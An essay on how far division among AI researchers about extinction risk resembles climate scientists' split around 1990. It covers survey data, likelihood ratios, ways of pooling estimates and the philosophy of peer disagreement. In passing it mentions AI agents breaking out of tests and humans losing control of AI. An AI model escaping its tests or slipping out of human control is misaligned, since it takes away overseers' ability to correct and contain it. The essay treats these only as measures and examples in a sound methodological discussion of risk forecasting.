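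Researchers have come to expect powerful AI sooner, but their opinions about what would happen next have stayed much the same. Portfolio reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected an even chance of machines that can do every task within 45 years, while those surveyed in 2024 expected it within 18. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of such machines. Someone who expects powerful AI sooner, but hasn't changed her mind about what it would do, has little reason to revise an extinction estimate that has no deadline.

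The repeated Gallup questions show a similar contrast, with a large rise in agreement about past warming and a small rise in agreement about future warming. In both fields, opinion changed most on questions where recent events could provide direct evidence.

The date at which climate scientists agreed also depends on whom we count. Conway (2013), in *Global warming consensus*, an article for NASA, discusses a review of 11,944 abstracts of climate papers published between 1991 and 2011. Two-thirds expressed no opinion on the cause of warming, and 97% of the rest endorsed a human cause. Conway takes the review to show that the consensus existed by 1991, when only 41% of Gallup's respondents thought the evidence substantiated human-caused warming.

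Part of the explanation may be that papers about the cause of warming come largely from people who study it, while Gallup questioned members of two broad scientific societies. Conway suspects that radiation specialists reached agreement in the 1980s, atmospheric scientists by the mid-1990s, and ocean and ice researchers in the early 2000s, but he had no data to test this. If he is right, a survey of a broad field can miss existing agreement among the most relevant specialists. AI Impacts also surveys a broad field, though nobody has established which AI researchers would be equivalent to the radiation specialists.

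### Theory and measurement

Climate scientists in 1990 disagreed about the consequences of a theory that nearly all of them accepted. Conway recalls that by 1979 the National Academy of Sciences had already found "no reason to doubt that climate change will result". Climate scientists also had a temperature record, so they could test their forecasts against each new decade of data.

AI researchers have no accepted theory that connects a system's capabilities to the chance of disaster. Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on safety at OpenAI and now leads AI science at the AI Now Institute, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be possible to disprove. On this view, the climate dispute was scientific because measurement could resolve it, while estimates of extinction risk are closer to statements of faith.

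The contrast was less sharp at the time than it looks now. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that climate scientists' belief in global warming seemed to rest heavily on intuition and general knowledge of the climate, and less on specific research. Parts of the AI argument can also be tested. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that an AI's attempt to make a deadly virus would probably fail because so many laboratory steps must go right. Researchers could test that claim safely with a harmless organism.

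This reply narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. Climate scientists' intuitions in 1990 rested on well-understood physics, while AI researchers would still have to guess how the steps combine even with a full set of test results. This difference gives the strongest reason to doubt that AI researchers will come to agree as climate scientists did about the human cause of warming.

### Who counts as an expert

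A climate scientist studies the climate, but an AI researcher can spend a career on image recognition without studying whether people could lose control of AI. Selecting the right experts made a large difference in climate research. Skeptical Science's *97 out of 100 climate experts think humans are causing global warming* traces its figure to two studies, the 2009 survey and a study of scientists who had signed public declarations for or against the consensus. An equally strict definition of an AI expert might include only people who publish mainly on AI's long-term risks, many of whom chose that work because they were already worried.

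Climate research had the same problem, but it mattered less because agreement reached well beyond the specialists. By 2009, 82% of earth scientists overall accepted that humans played a significant role in climate change.

The same check is possible for AI. If the case for danger is sound, concern should spread among researchers who don't work on safety, but so far it has risen only slightly. Concern does extend beyond safety researchers, though. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the mean estimate in March 2026 on Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users need no AI credentials, was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

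### Self-selected samples

People who choose to give their opinions about AI risk can differ greatly from other researchers. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for AI authors, although the audience also had to choose from probability ranges. SMARTmania describes a more selective group of twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, interviewed on video by the non-profit Palisade Research. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it recruited through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented.

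If the 10% who answered AI Impacts' 2024 survey were even partly self-selected in this way, its results could exaggerate both how concerned and how divided researchers are. The 2007 climate survey is much less vulnerable to this problem because, according to The Journalist's Resource, nearly half of those eligible responded.

The climate surveys from the years of greatest division were not much less prone to self-selection than the AI surveys. The newsletter's survey had a response rate of 22% and Greenpeace's had 28%. The 1991 survey relied on volunteers. AI Impacts had lower response rates than the newsletter or Greenpeace, but it wrote to authors from defined lists and got far more replies. Self-selection is a good reason to distrust small differences between the two fields, but it doesn't explain why nearly every survey of both found wide disagreement.

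### How people respond to the danger

The probability of disaster depends on what people do to prevent it. Stewart and colleagues asked about warming under business-as-usual emissions, so their respondents didn't have to predict climate policy. AI Impacts' extinction questions set no such condition, so some of the disagreement among its respondents may be about what governments and companies will do.

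Assumptions about safeguards may have a large effect on the answers. In the Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but only five when they assumed practical safeguards. The organisers of the Harvard event added "unimpeded" to their version of the extinction question, which may have led some people to disregard future safeguards and give higher numbers.

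However, this difference is only between particular questions, and some climate questions had the same ambiguity. The newsletter asked for the chance of 2°C of warming within a century without specifying future emissions, so some of the disagreement in 1990 may also have been about policy. AI Impacts could remove the ambiguity by asking one group to assume strong safeguards and another to assume none.

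### A gradual change and a single event

Climate scientists' growing agreement about warming may be a poor guide to whether AI researchers will come to agree about extinction risk. Temperature rises by fractions of a degree, so a forecast can be nearly right, and scientists can correct it as readings come in. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, and if it did, nobody would be left to confirm the forecast. Ten more years without a disaster would hardly count against the forecast of a researcher who puts the total risk at 10% and expects the danger to come later.

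Some climate questions also concern events that are hard to reverse, such as the break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. These questions are a better match for the question of extinction, and specialists remained widely divided on them after most climate scientists had accepted that humans were causing warming. AI researchers can also track gradual changes, such as the length of tasks a system can complete alone or how often agents break out of tests. Before they could use these measures as climate scientists used the temperature record, they would have to agree on which readings indicate danger.

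## What expert division is evidence of

AI researchers are divided about extinction risk, as climate scientists were around 1990 about a danger that turned out to be real. This resemblance is little evidence by itself that the AI risk is real, because experts may divide just as often over dangers that turn out to be imaginary.

### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here the observation is that experts are divided while the science is young. The rival hypotheses are that the hazard is real and that it is a false alarm. To take the division into account, we multiply the odds that the hazard is real by the ratio:

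odds after = odds before × P(division | real hazard) / P(division | false alarm).

Suppose that 90% of real hazards and 80% of false alarms divide experts early on. (All the percentages in this example are invented.) The ratio is 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.125. Someone who gave the hazard a 10% chance of being real before hearing about the division had odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives 1.125 to 9, or 1 to 8, which is a probability of 11.1%, about one percentage point higher than before.

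Early agreement in either direction would have changed her estimate much more than division did. Suppose experts quickly agree on the danger for 8% of real hazards and 2% of false alarms, and quickly agree on safety for 2% of real hazards and 18% of false alarms. Agreement on the danger would then raise her estimate from 10% to 31%, and agreement on safety would lower it to 1.2%.

Other assumptions give division more force, in either direction.

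| Assumption | Real hazards that divide experts | False alarms that divide experts | Likelihood ratio | A 10% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all young hazards cause division | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 11.1% |
| Experts usually recognise real hazards early | 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 6.5% |
| Experts usually dismiss false alarms early | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| The division has lasted through decades of good data | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 2.7% |

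Division among experts is evidence against a hazard if false alarms divide experts more often than real hazards do. This is most plausible when the division has lasted a long time. Evidence of a real hazard usually accumulates and persuades doubters. If the alarm is false, the only evidence is that no harm has occurred, which believers can attribute to luck or to its being too soon. If climate scientists had still been evenly split in 2013 over whether humans were causing global warming, their division would have been a serious argument against a human cause.

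A lasting dispute among experts is evidence against a hazard only if their data bear on the question. AI research is 70 years old, but machines that can outwit people didn't exist for nearly all of that time, so researchers have far less than 70 years of evidence about them. The argument also fails if someone is keeping the dispute alive. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, a review of philosophical work on scientific agreement, reports Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's argument that politically motivated outsiders manufactured much of the controversy over climate change. The more often this happens with real hazards, the less a lasting dispute suggests that a hazard isn't real.

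### Choosing the case that was vindicated

Early surveys found climate scientists divided over both a real danger and a false alarm. In Gallup's 1991 survey, 41% thought the evidence showed human-caused warming, which later evidence confirmed. In Greenpeace's 1992 survey, scientists were almost evenly split over the danger of a runaway greenhouse effect, which physicists now consider unlikely. The split alone would not have shown which danger was real. Two cases can't establish how often dangers that divide scientists prove real, and Greenpeace's question was loosely worded.

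People who compare AI with climate change usually choose climate change because the scientists who worried about it turned out to be right, which is a selection error. Studying only real hazards can show how often they divide experts, but calculating the likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often false alarms do. A doctor who interviewed only lung cancer patients would find that most of them drank coffee, but could not tell from this whether coffee causes cancer. Sceptics make the same error when they list only failed predictions of doom.

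It is easy to overestimate how often dissenters and alarms prove right. Miller remarks that for every Galileo, there are hundreds of misguided contrarians who have been forgotten. Fewer books and repeat surveys cover alarms that came to nothing.

A fairer sample would include suspected hazards that scientists later cleared. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman studied several disputes, including those over smoking, which causes cancer, and coffee, which doesn't. They measured disagreement through the networks of citations between papers, which tend to separate into clusters when researchers are divided. As a consensus formed, these divisions mattered less to the network's overall structure. Critics objected that the method didn't distinguish citations that dispute a paper from those that support it.

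*Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman's reply, distinguishes three patterns. Climate research moved in a spiral, as answers quickly led to new questions. Research on smoking in the 1950s went round in circles over old questions. Research on vaccines and autism stayed flat, because scientists were responding to irrelevant criticism from outside. The debates that the Forecasting Research Institute organised on AI risk look more like the circular pattern, since months of argument changed few minds. The 1950s smoking research was circular even though the hazard was real, so a circular debate does not show that there is no risk.

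To estimate the ratio properly, researchers could list every alarm that scientists raised in some past period, record how divided the relevant experts were within ten years, and check which alarms were justified. This would be difficult because pollsters mostly survey scientists about questions already in dispute. The surveys would probably overstate division over both real hazards and false alarms, which would push the estimate towards 1.

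### The level of concern

How much experts disagree is separate from how high they put the risk. If half of AI researchers put the risk at 0.001% and the other half at 0.1%, their estimates would differ by a factor of 100, but nobody would be very worried. If they all put it at 40%, there would be good reason for alarm even though they weren't divided.

In the early 1990s, the more common answer among climate scientists would have been a better guide than the amount of disagreement. By the Environmental Defense Fund's account of the Gallup survey, believers in human-caused warming outnumbered disbelievers by 66% to 10%. In the Greenpeace survey, those who answered "probably not" outnumbered those who answered "probably" by 47% to 13%. The larger group was right in both cases. The more useful result of the 2024 AI survey is therefore that half of the respondents gave an extinction-level outcome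 at least a 10% chance, and dismissing the survey because the answers vary ignores this. How much weight that result deserves depends on whether researchers would give lower numbers if the danger were not real, which nobody has been able to test.

### Two ways to pool estimates

A reader who wants a single number from a divided group has to choose a rule for combining the answers. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.1%, 5% and 50%. Their mean is 18.4%. The main alternative to the mean is the geometric mean of the odds. The experts' odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 19 and 1 to 1, and the cube root of their product is about 1 to 27, or a probability of 3.6%.

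The rules also react differently when one expert becomes more extreme.

| Rule | Answers of 0.1%, 5% and 50% | Lowest answer falls to 0.001% | Highest answer rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18.4% | 18.3% | 31.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% | 0.8% | 7.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the expert with the lowest estimate changes it from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls by more than three-quarters. If that expert answered zero, the geometric mean would be zero.

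The mean is the right rule for someone who believes that exactly one of the experts has the correct model of the world but has no idea which, because she gives each an equal chance of being right. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on a forum about reasoning, considers a person in this position who has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric rule gives 3.2%. The difference matters most when one of the estimates is alarming. Few people would drive across a bridge if one engineer gave it a 50% chance of collapsing today and another gave it a one in a trillion chance, yet the geometric rule would put the danger at one in a million.

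Those who prefer the geometric rule treat each answer as an imperfect reading of the same evidence. They also value its consistency. Suppose researchers make a discovery that is ten times as likely if disaster is coming as if it isn't. The geometric rule gives 27% whether the three experts revise their estimates before we combine them or we combine the estimates first and then revise the result. Under the mean, revising first gives 42% and combining first gives 69%. Defenders of the mean can reply that the discovery should also increase our trust in the worried expert, who had thought such a discovery more likely than the others did. Once we allow for that, the mean gives 69% in either order.

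Supporters of the geometric rule also point out that it has tended to be more accurate than the mean on large sets of ordinary forecasting questions. Few of those questions involve dangers as rare as one in a million, so the record is only a limited guide here.

The same choice arises when one person is unsure about each step of an argument. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty about the steps spans several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. But a government has to act before it knows which world it is in. If the risk had a 90% chance of being 1% and a 10% chance of being 60%, the typical world would be fairly safe, but the overall chance of disaster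 would be 6.9%.

### Ignorance behind the numbers

Experts who give different probabilities may disagree less than it seems. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star must be between one in six and four in six. From the faces they have seen, readers might guess one in three.

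Lohn suggests describing an expert's opinion in the same way, with three shares that add up to 100%: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first share divided by the sum of the first two. He applies this to the institute's 2023 project, where the sceptical and concerned groups started with probabilities of about 0.1% and 25%. The sceptics could have had shares of 0.05%, 49.95% and 50%, and the concerned group shares of 0.05%, 0.15% and 99.8%. The groups would then have agreed on how strong the case for catastrophe was, and differed only on the case against it and how much they didn't know.

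That is a mathematical possibility, and Lohn doesn't claim that it describes the real groups, who gave different positive reasons for their views. But his method shows how much a combined estimate can depend on what experts mean by their answers. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined certainty is 32%. If they represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen, a standard rule for combining the answers gives 4%.

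Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is. These two questions would be easy to add to the AI surveys. He accepts that the answers would still be guesses. They could also alarm people needlessly, because someone who knows almost nothing about a subject must call a catastrophe highly plausible, even though the same reasoning makes a safe outcome highly plausible too.

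### Narayanan and Kapoor on probabilities in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use any such numbers to make policy, because a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster who wants to influence policy must therefore be able to justify the forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to do that.

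One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events, as car insurers do with accidents. Forecasters have tried comparing AI with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superhuman machine or lose control of it. titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but only from today's technology.

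Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky enough to ruin agriculture. AI researchers have nothing comparable, so they are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

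A good track record might make up for the missing explanation, but they argue that no record could reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good except that he never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different events, ranging from very unlikely to nearly certain, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under a common scoring rule.

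That number depends on their set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. Larger errors would show sooner. Someone who kept giving a 1% chance to one-in-a-million events would look wrong after about 300 of them, since about three should have happened by then if 1% were right. Exaggeration is therefore detectable in principle, but nobody has hundreds of settled questions that resemble extinction by AI, and that still supports their main conclusion.

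They also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate can signal commitment to the AI safety movement. Some scoring rules also infinitely penalize a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that happens, which encourages cautious people to give higher estimates. The last reason doesn't apply to the AI Impacts surveys, which don't score their respondents' predictions.

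Narayanan and Kapoor admit that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they set this aside because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions. A reader replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a forecast of a risk they say nobody can forecast. They recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. This is a fair objection to their policy advice, but it doesn't supply the missing justification for any particular estimate of the risk.

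### Yudkowsky and Soares on an immature field

*If Anyone Builds It*, the companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes the division as a sign that AI research is immature. It contrasts the field with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and says that practically all of the project's scientists would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe. This is a guess, not a survey result, and the comparison is loose. Agreement is much easier about nuclear war, which is dangerous because bombs work as designed, than about an AI disaster that depends on machines doing what their designers don't intend.

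Yudkowsky and Soares's inference that the field is immature is still strong. If, to use invented numbers again, 90% of immature fields and 20% of mature ones are divided over basic dangers, division has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of immaturity. But an immature field isn't necessarily dangerous. To get from immaturity to danger, they still need their claim that companies can build powerful systems without understanding them.

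They acknowledge that disagreement doesn't establish their thesis, and they advise readers to study the arguments on each side. Their more modest claim is that a lack of consensus is no evidence that things are fine, which is correct if real hazards divide experts at least as often as false alarms do.

### Karnofsky on the missing experts

If nobody is an expert on the question, the surveys haven't measured expert division. Karnofsky argued in *AI Timelines* (2021) that no field of experts was devoted to forecasting when AI would transform the world. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned reports on the subject. The reports drew on neuroscience, economics, history and the philosophy of probability as well as AI, and no job or qualification covers all of these. He wrote that relying only on AI researchers would be like relying on solar energy or oil companies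 to forecast climate change. They have some of the relevant knowledge, but building a technology is different from predicting its effects.

Karnofsky was writing about when powerful AI would arrive and how much it would matter, but his point applies even more strongly to extinction, which also depends on politics and warfare. His point makes the division less informative for everyone, because neither sceptics who cite the lack of agreement nor worried people who cite the high estimates can treat their evidence as a verdict by qualified judges.

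He sympathised with people who wanted to wait for a mature field with hundreds or thousands of experts, and agreed that discussion was small and insular. But he gave three reasons not to wait. First, there might not be time. If greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and climate science didn't exist, he thought it would be a bad idea to spend decades building the science before cutting emissions. Second, taking a claim seriously attracts critics, who may find its flaws. Third, a true idea could never gain a consensus if everyone ignored ideas that lacked one.

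These reasons would also support many other alarming claims, including false ones. Someone who expected an alien invasion could also say that there was no time to wait. Karnofsky answers that a lack of consensus should make people examine a claim harder, and that they should act only if they have looked for flaws and found none. Open Philanthropy had paid outside specialists to review most of its reports. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an independent critique, judged the reviewers of all but two of the reports credible and found his forecasts reasonable given the reports. But reviewing a report on computing costs or economic growth does not mean endorsing an argument about extinction.

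### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers have asked what someone should do when an equally capable person disagrees with them. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who are equally good at arithmetic working out each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident and take the other's answer about as seriously as their own. Neither can reasonably say "I'm right, so you must have made the mistake", because that assumes what is in dispute.

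Adam Elga defends a similar rule, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Before you disagree with someone, you should ask how likely each of you would be to be right if you did. If you think the chances would be equal, you should still think so after you disagree. Otherwise you could decide that you had been right in most of a series of disagreements, and conclude that you were the better judge without checking any answers.

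On this view, division among AI researchers is evidence against any confident opinion. A researcher who is certain that AI is harmless and another who is certain that it will kill everyone should both move towards the middle, provided they regard each other as peers. In the institute's 2023 project, the median sceptic's final estimate was 0.12% and the median concerned participant's was 20%. Weighting these equally gives 10% using the mean and 1.7% using the geometric mean of the odds, so people who accept Elga's view would still have to choose a pooling rule.

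Elga's own account of complicated disputes may explain why the participants changed their views so little. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many connected moral and factual questions, so each has reason to think the other a poor judge of the subject, and they no longer count as peers. The participants in the 2023 project similarly disagreed about how fast the world changes and how far to trust long theoretical arguments. But Christensen requires people to assess an opponent's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. If those wider disagreements are part of the dispute, neither side may use them to dismiss the other.

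Other philosophers, notably Thomas Kelly, reply that someone who has reasoned well from the evidence can be justified in keeping their view when others disagree. Even if this is true, it is of little use to a government official who can't tell which of the disagreeing experts has reasoned well.

### When agreement would indicate knowledge

Experts have agreed on falsehoods, so the agreement some people are waiting for among AI researchers might not be reliable. From the mid-1950s, doctors believed for about thirty years that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the theory that bacteria were responsible, most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria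 to show that they were responsible, and he later shared a Nobel Prize. Miller uses the case in *When is consensus knowledge based?* to show how separate influences can push people towards the same mistake.

Miller argues that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when it meets three conditions. The experts must share basic standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their main terms. Several kinds of evidence must appear to support the conclusion. And the experts who agree must be diverse in ways that matter to the question. He points out that if every study that found passive smoking harmless had received tobacco industry money, we would have reason to doubt the result, however varied the studies were.

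By 2013 climate scientists came reasonably close to meeting these conditions on the human cause of warming. They had a common definition of global temperature and evidence from thermometers, satellites and the different temperature patterns that the sun and greenhouse gases would produce. Earth scientists in many specialities and countries also agreed on the cause.

A sudden agreement among AI researchers would be harder to trust, because respondents understand an extinction-level outcome in different ways and no accepted measurements show how close it is. Agreement would also be suspect if it came mostly from one group, such as AI company employees agreeing that AI is safe or members of the AI safety movement agreeing that it is deadly.

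Disagreement also does not prove that nobody knows the answer. People who know it may fail to convince others because of misunderstandings or personal rivalries. Aviezer Tucker, in *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003), holds that consensus is neither sufficient nor necessary for presuming that scientists have knowledge. Complete agreement is too much to expect from a large group. Miller considers 100 people who each have a 95% chance of accepting some claim. The chance that all of them accept it is only 0.6%, although more than 90 almost certainly will.

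Experts sometimes pretend to agree, too. In 1956 leading geneticists signed a report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences that hid their major disagreements about safe doses. According to the historian John Beatty, whom Miller cites, they feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. By disagreeing openly, AI researchers at least give the public a more honest picture of expert opinion.

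### Acting without consensus

Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on its cost and on how much risk it removes, as well as on the size of the risk. Let *c* be the cost as a share of the loss that a disaster would cause, and *f* the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes. It is worth taking if the probability of disaster is higher than

*c* / *f*.

The three experts at 0.1%, 5% and 50% might each consider a precaution that would halve the risk. If it required giving up 0.01% of what could be lost, it would be worth taking at any probability above 0.02%, so all three should support it. If it required giving up 5%, the threshold would be 10%, and only the most worried expert should support it. Experts who disagree widely can therefore all have reason to support a precaution that requires a small sacrifice, but whether a large sacrifice is justified depends on who is right.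 This fits the AI surveys, in which researchers mostly support more safety research but are split over slowing down.

The calculation has limits. Some people value all possible future lives so highly that it would justify almost any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The fraction *f* is also as disputed as the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to make things worse, in which case *f* would be negative.

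An overall estimate of extinction risk doesn't reveal *f* either. Another reader of their essay gave the example of astronomers who are sure that people would deflect any asteroid heading for Earth. Those astronomers could put the chance of an impact near zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. For policy, asking AI researchers how much a specific measure would change the risk would be more useful than asking again how large the risk is.

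Demanding that scientists agree before anyone acts can also do harm. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, whose work Miller reviews, argue that this demand sets too high a standard and may silence legitimate dissent. Kirstin Borgerson adds that people may need less certainty to act on a claim than to know it is true. If governments made that distinction, companies seeking to delay regulation would have less reason to manufacture doubt.
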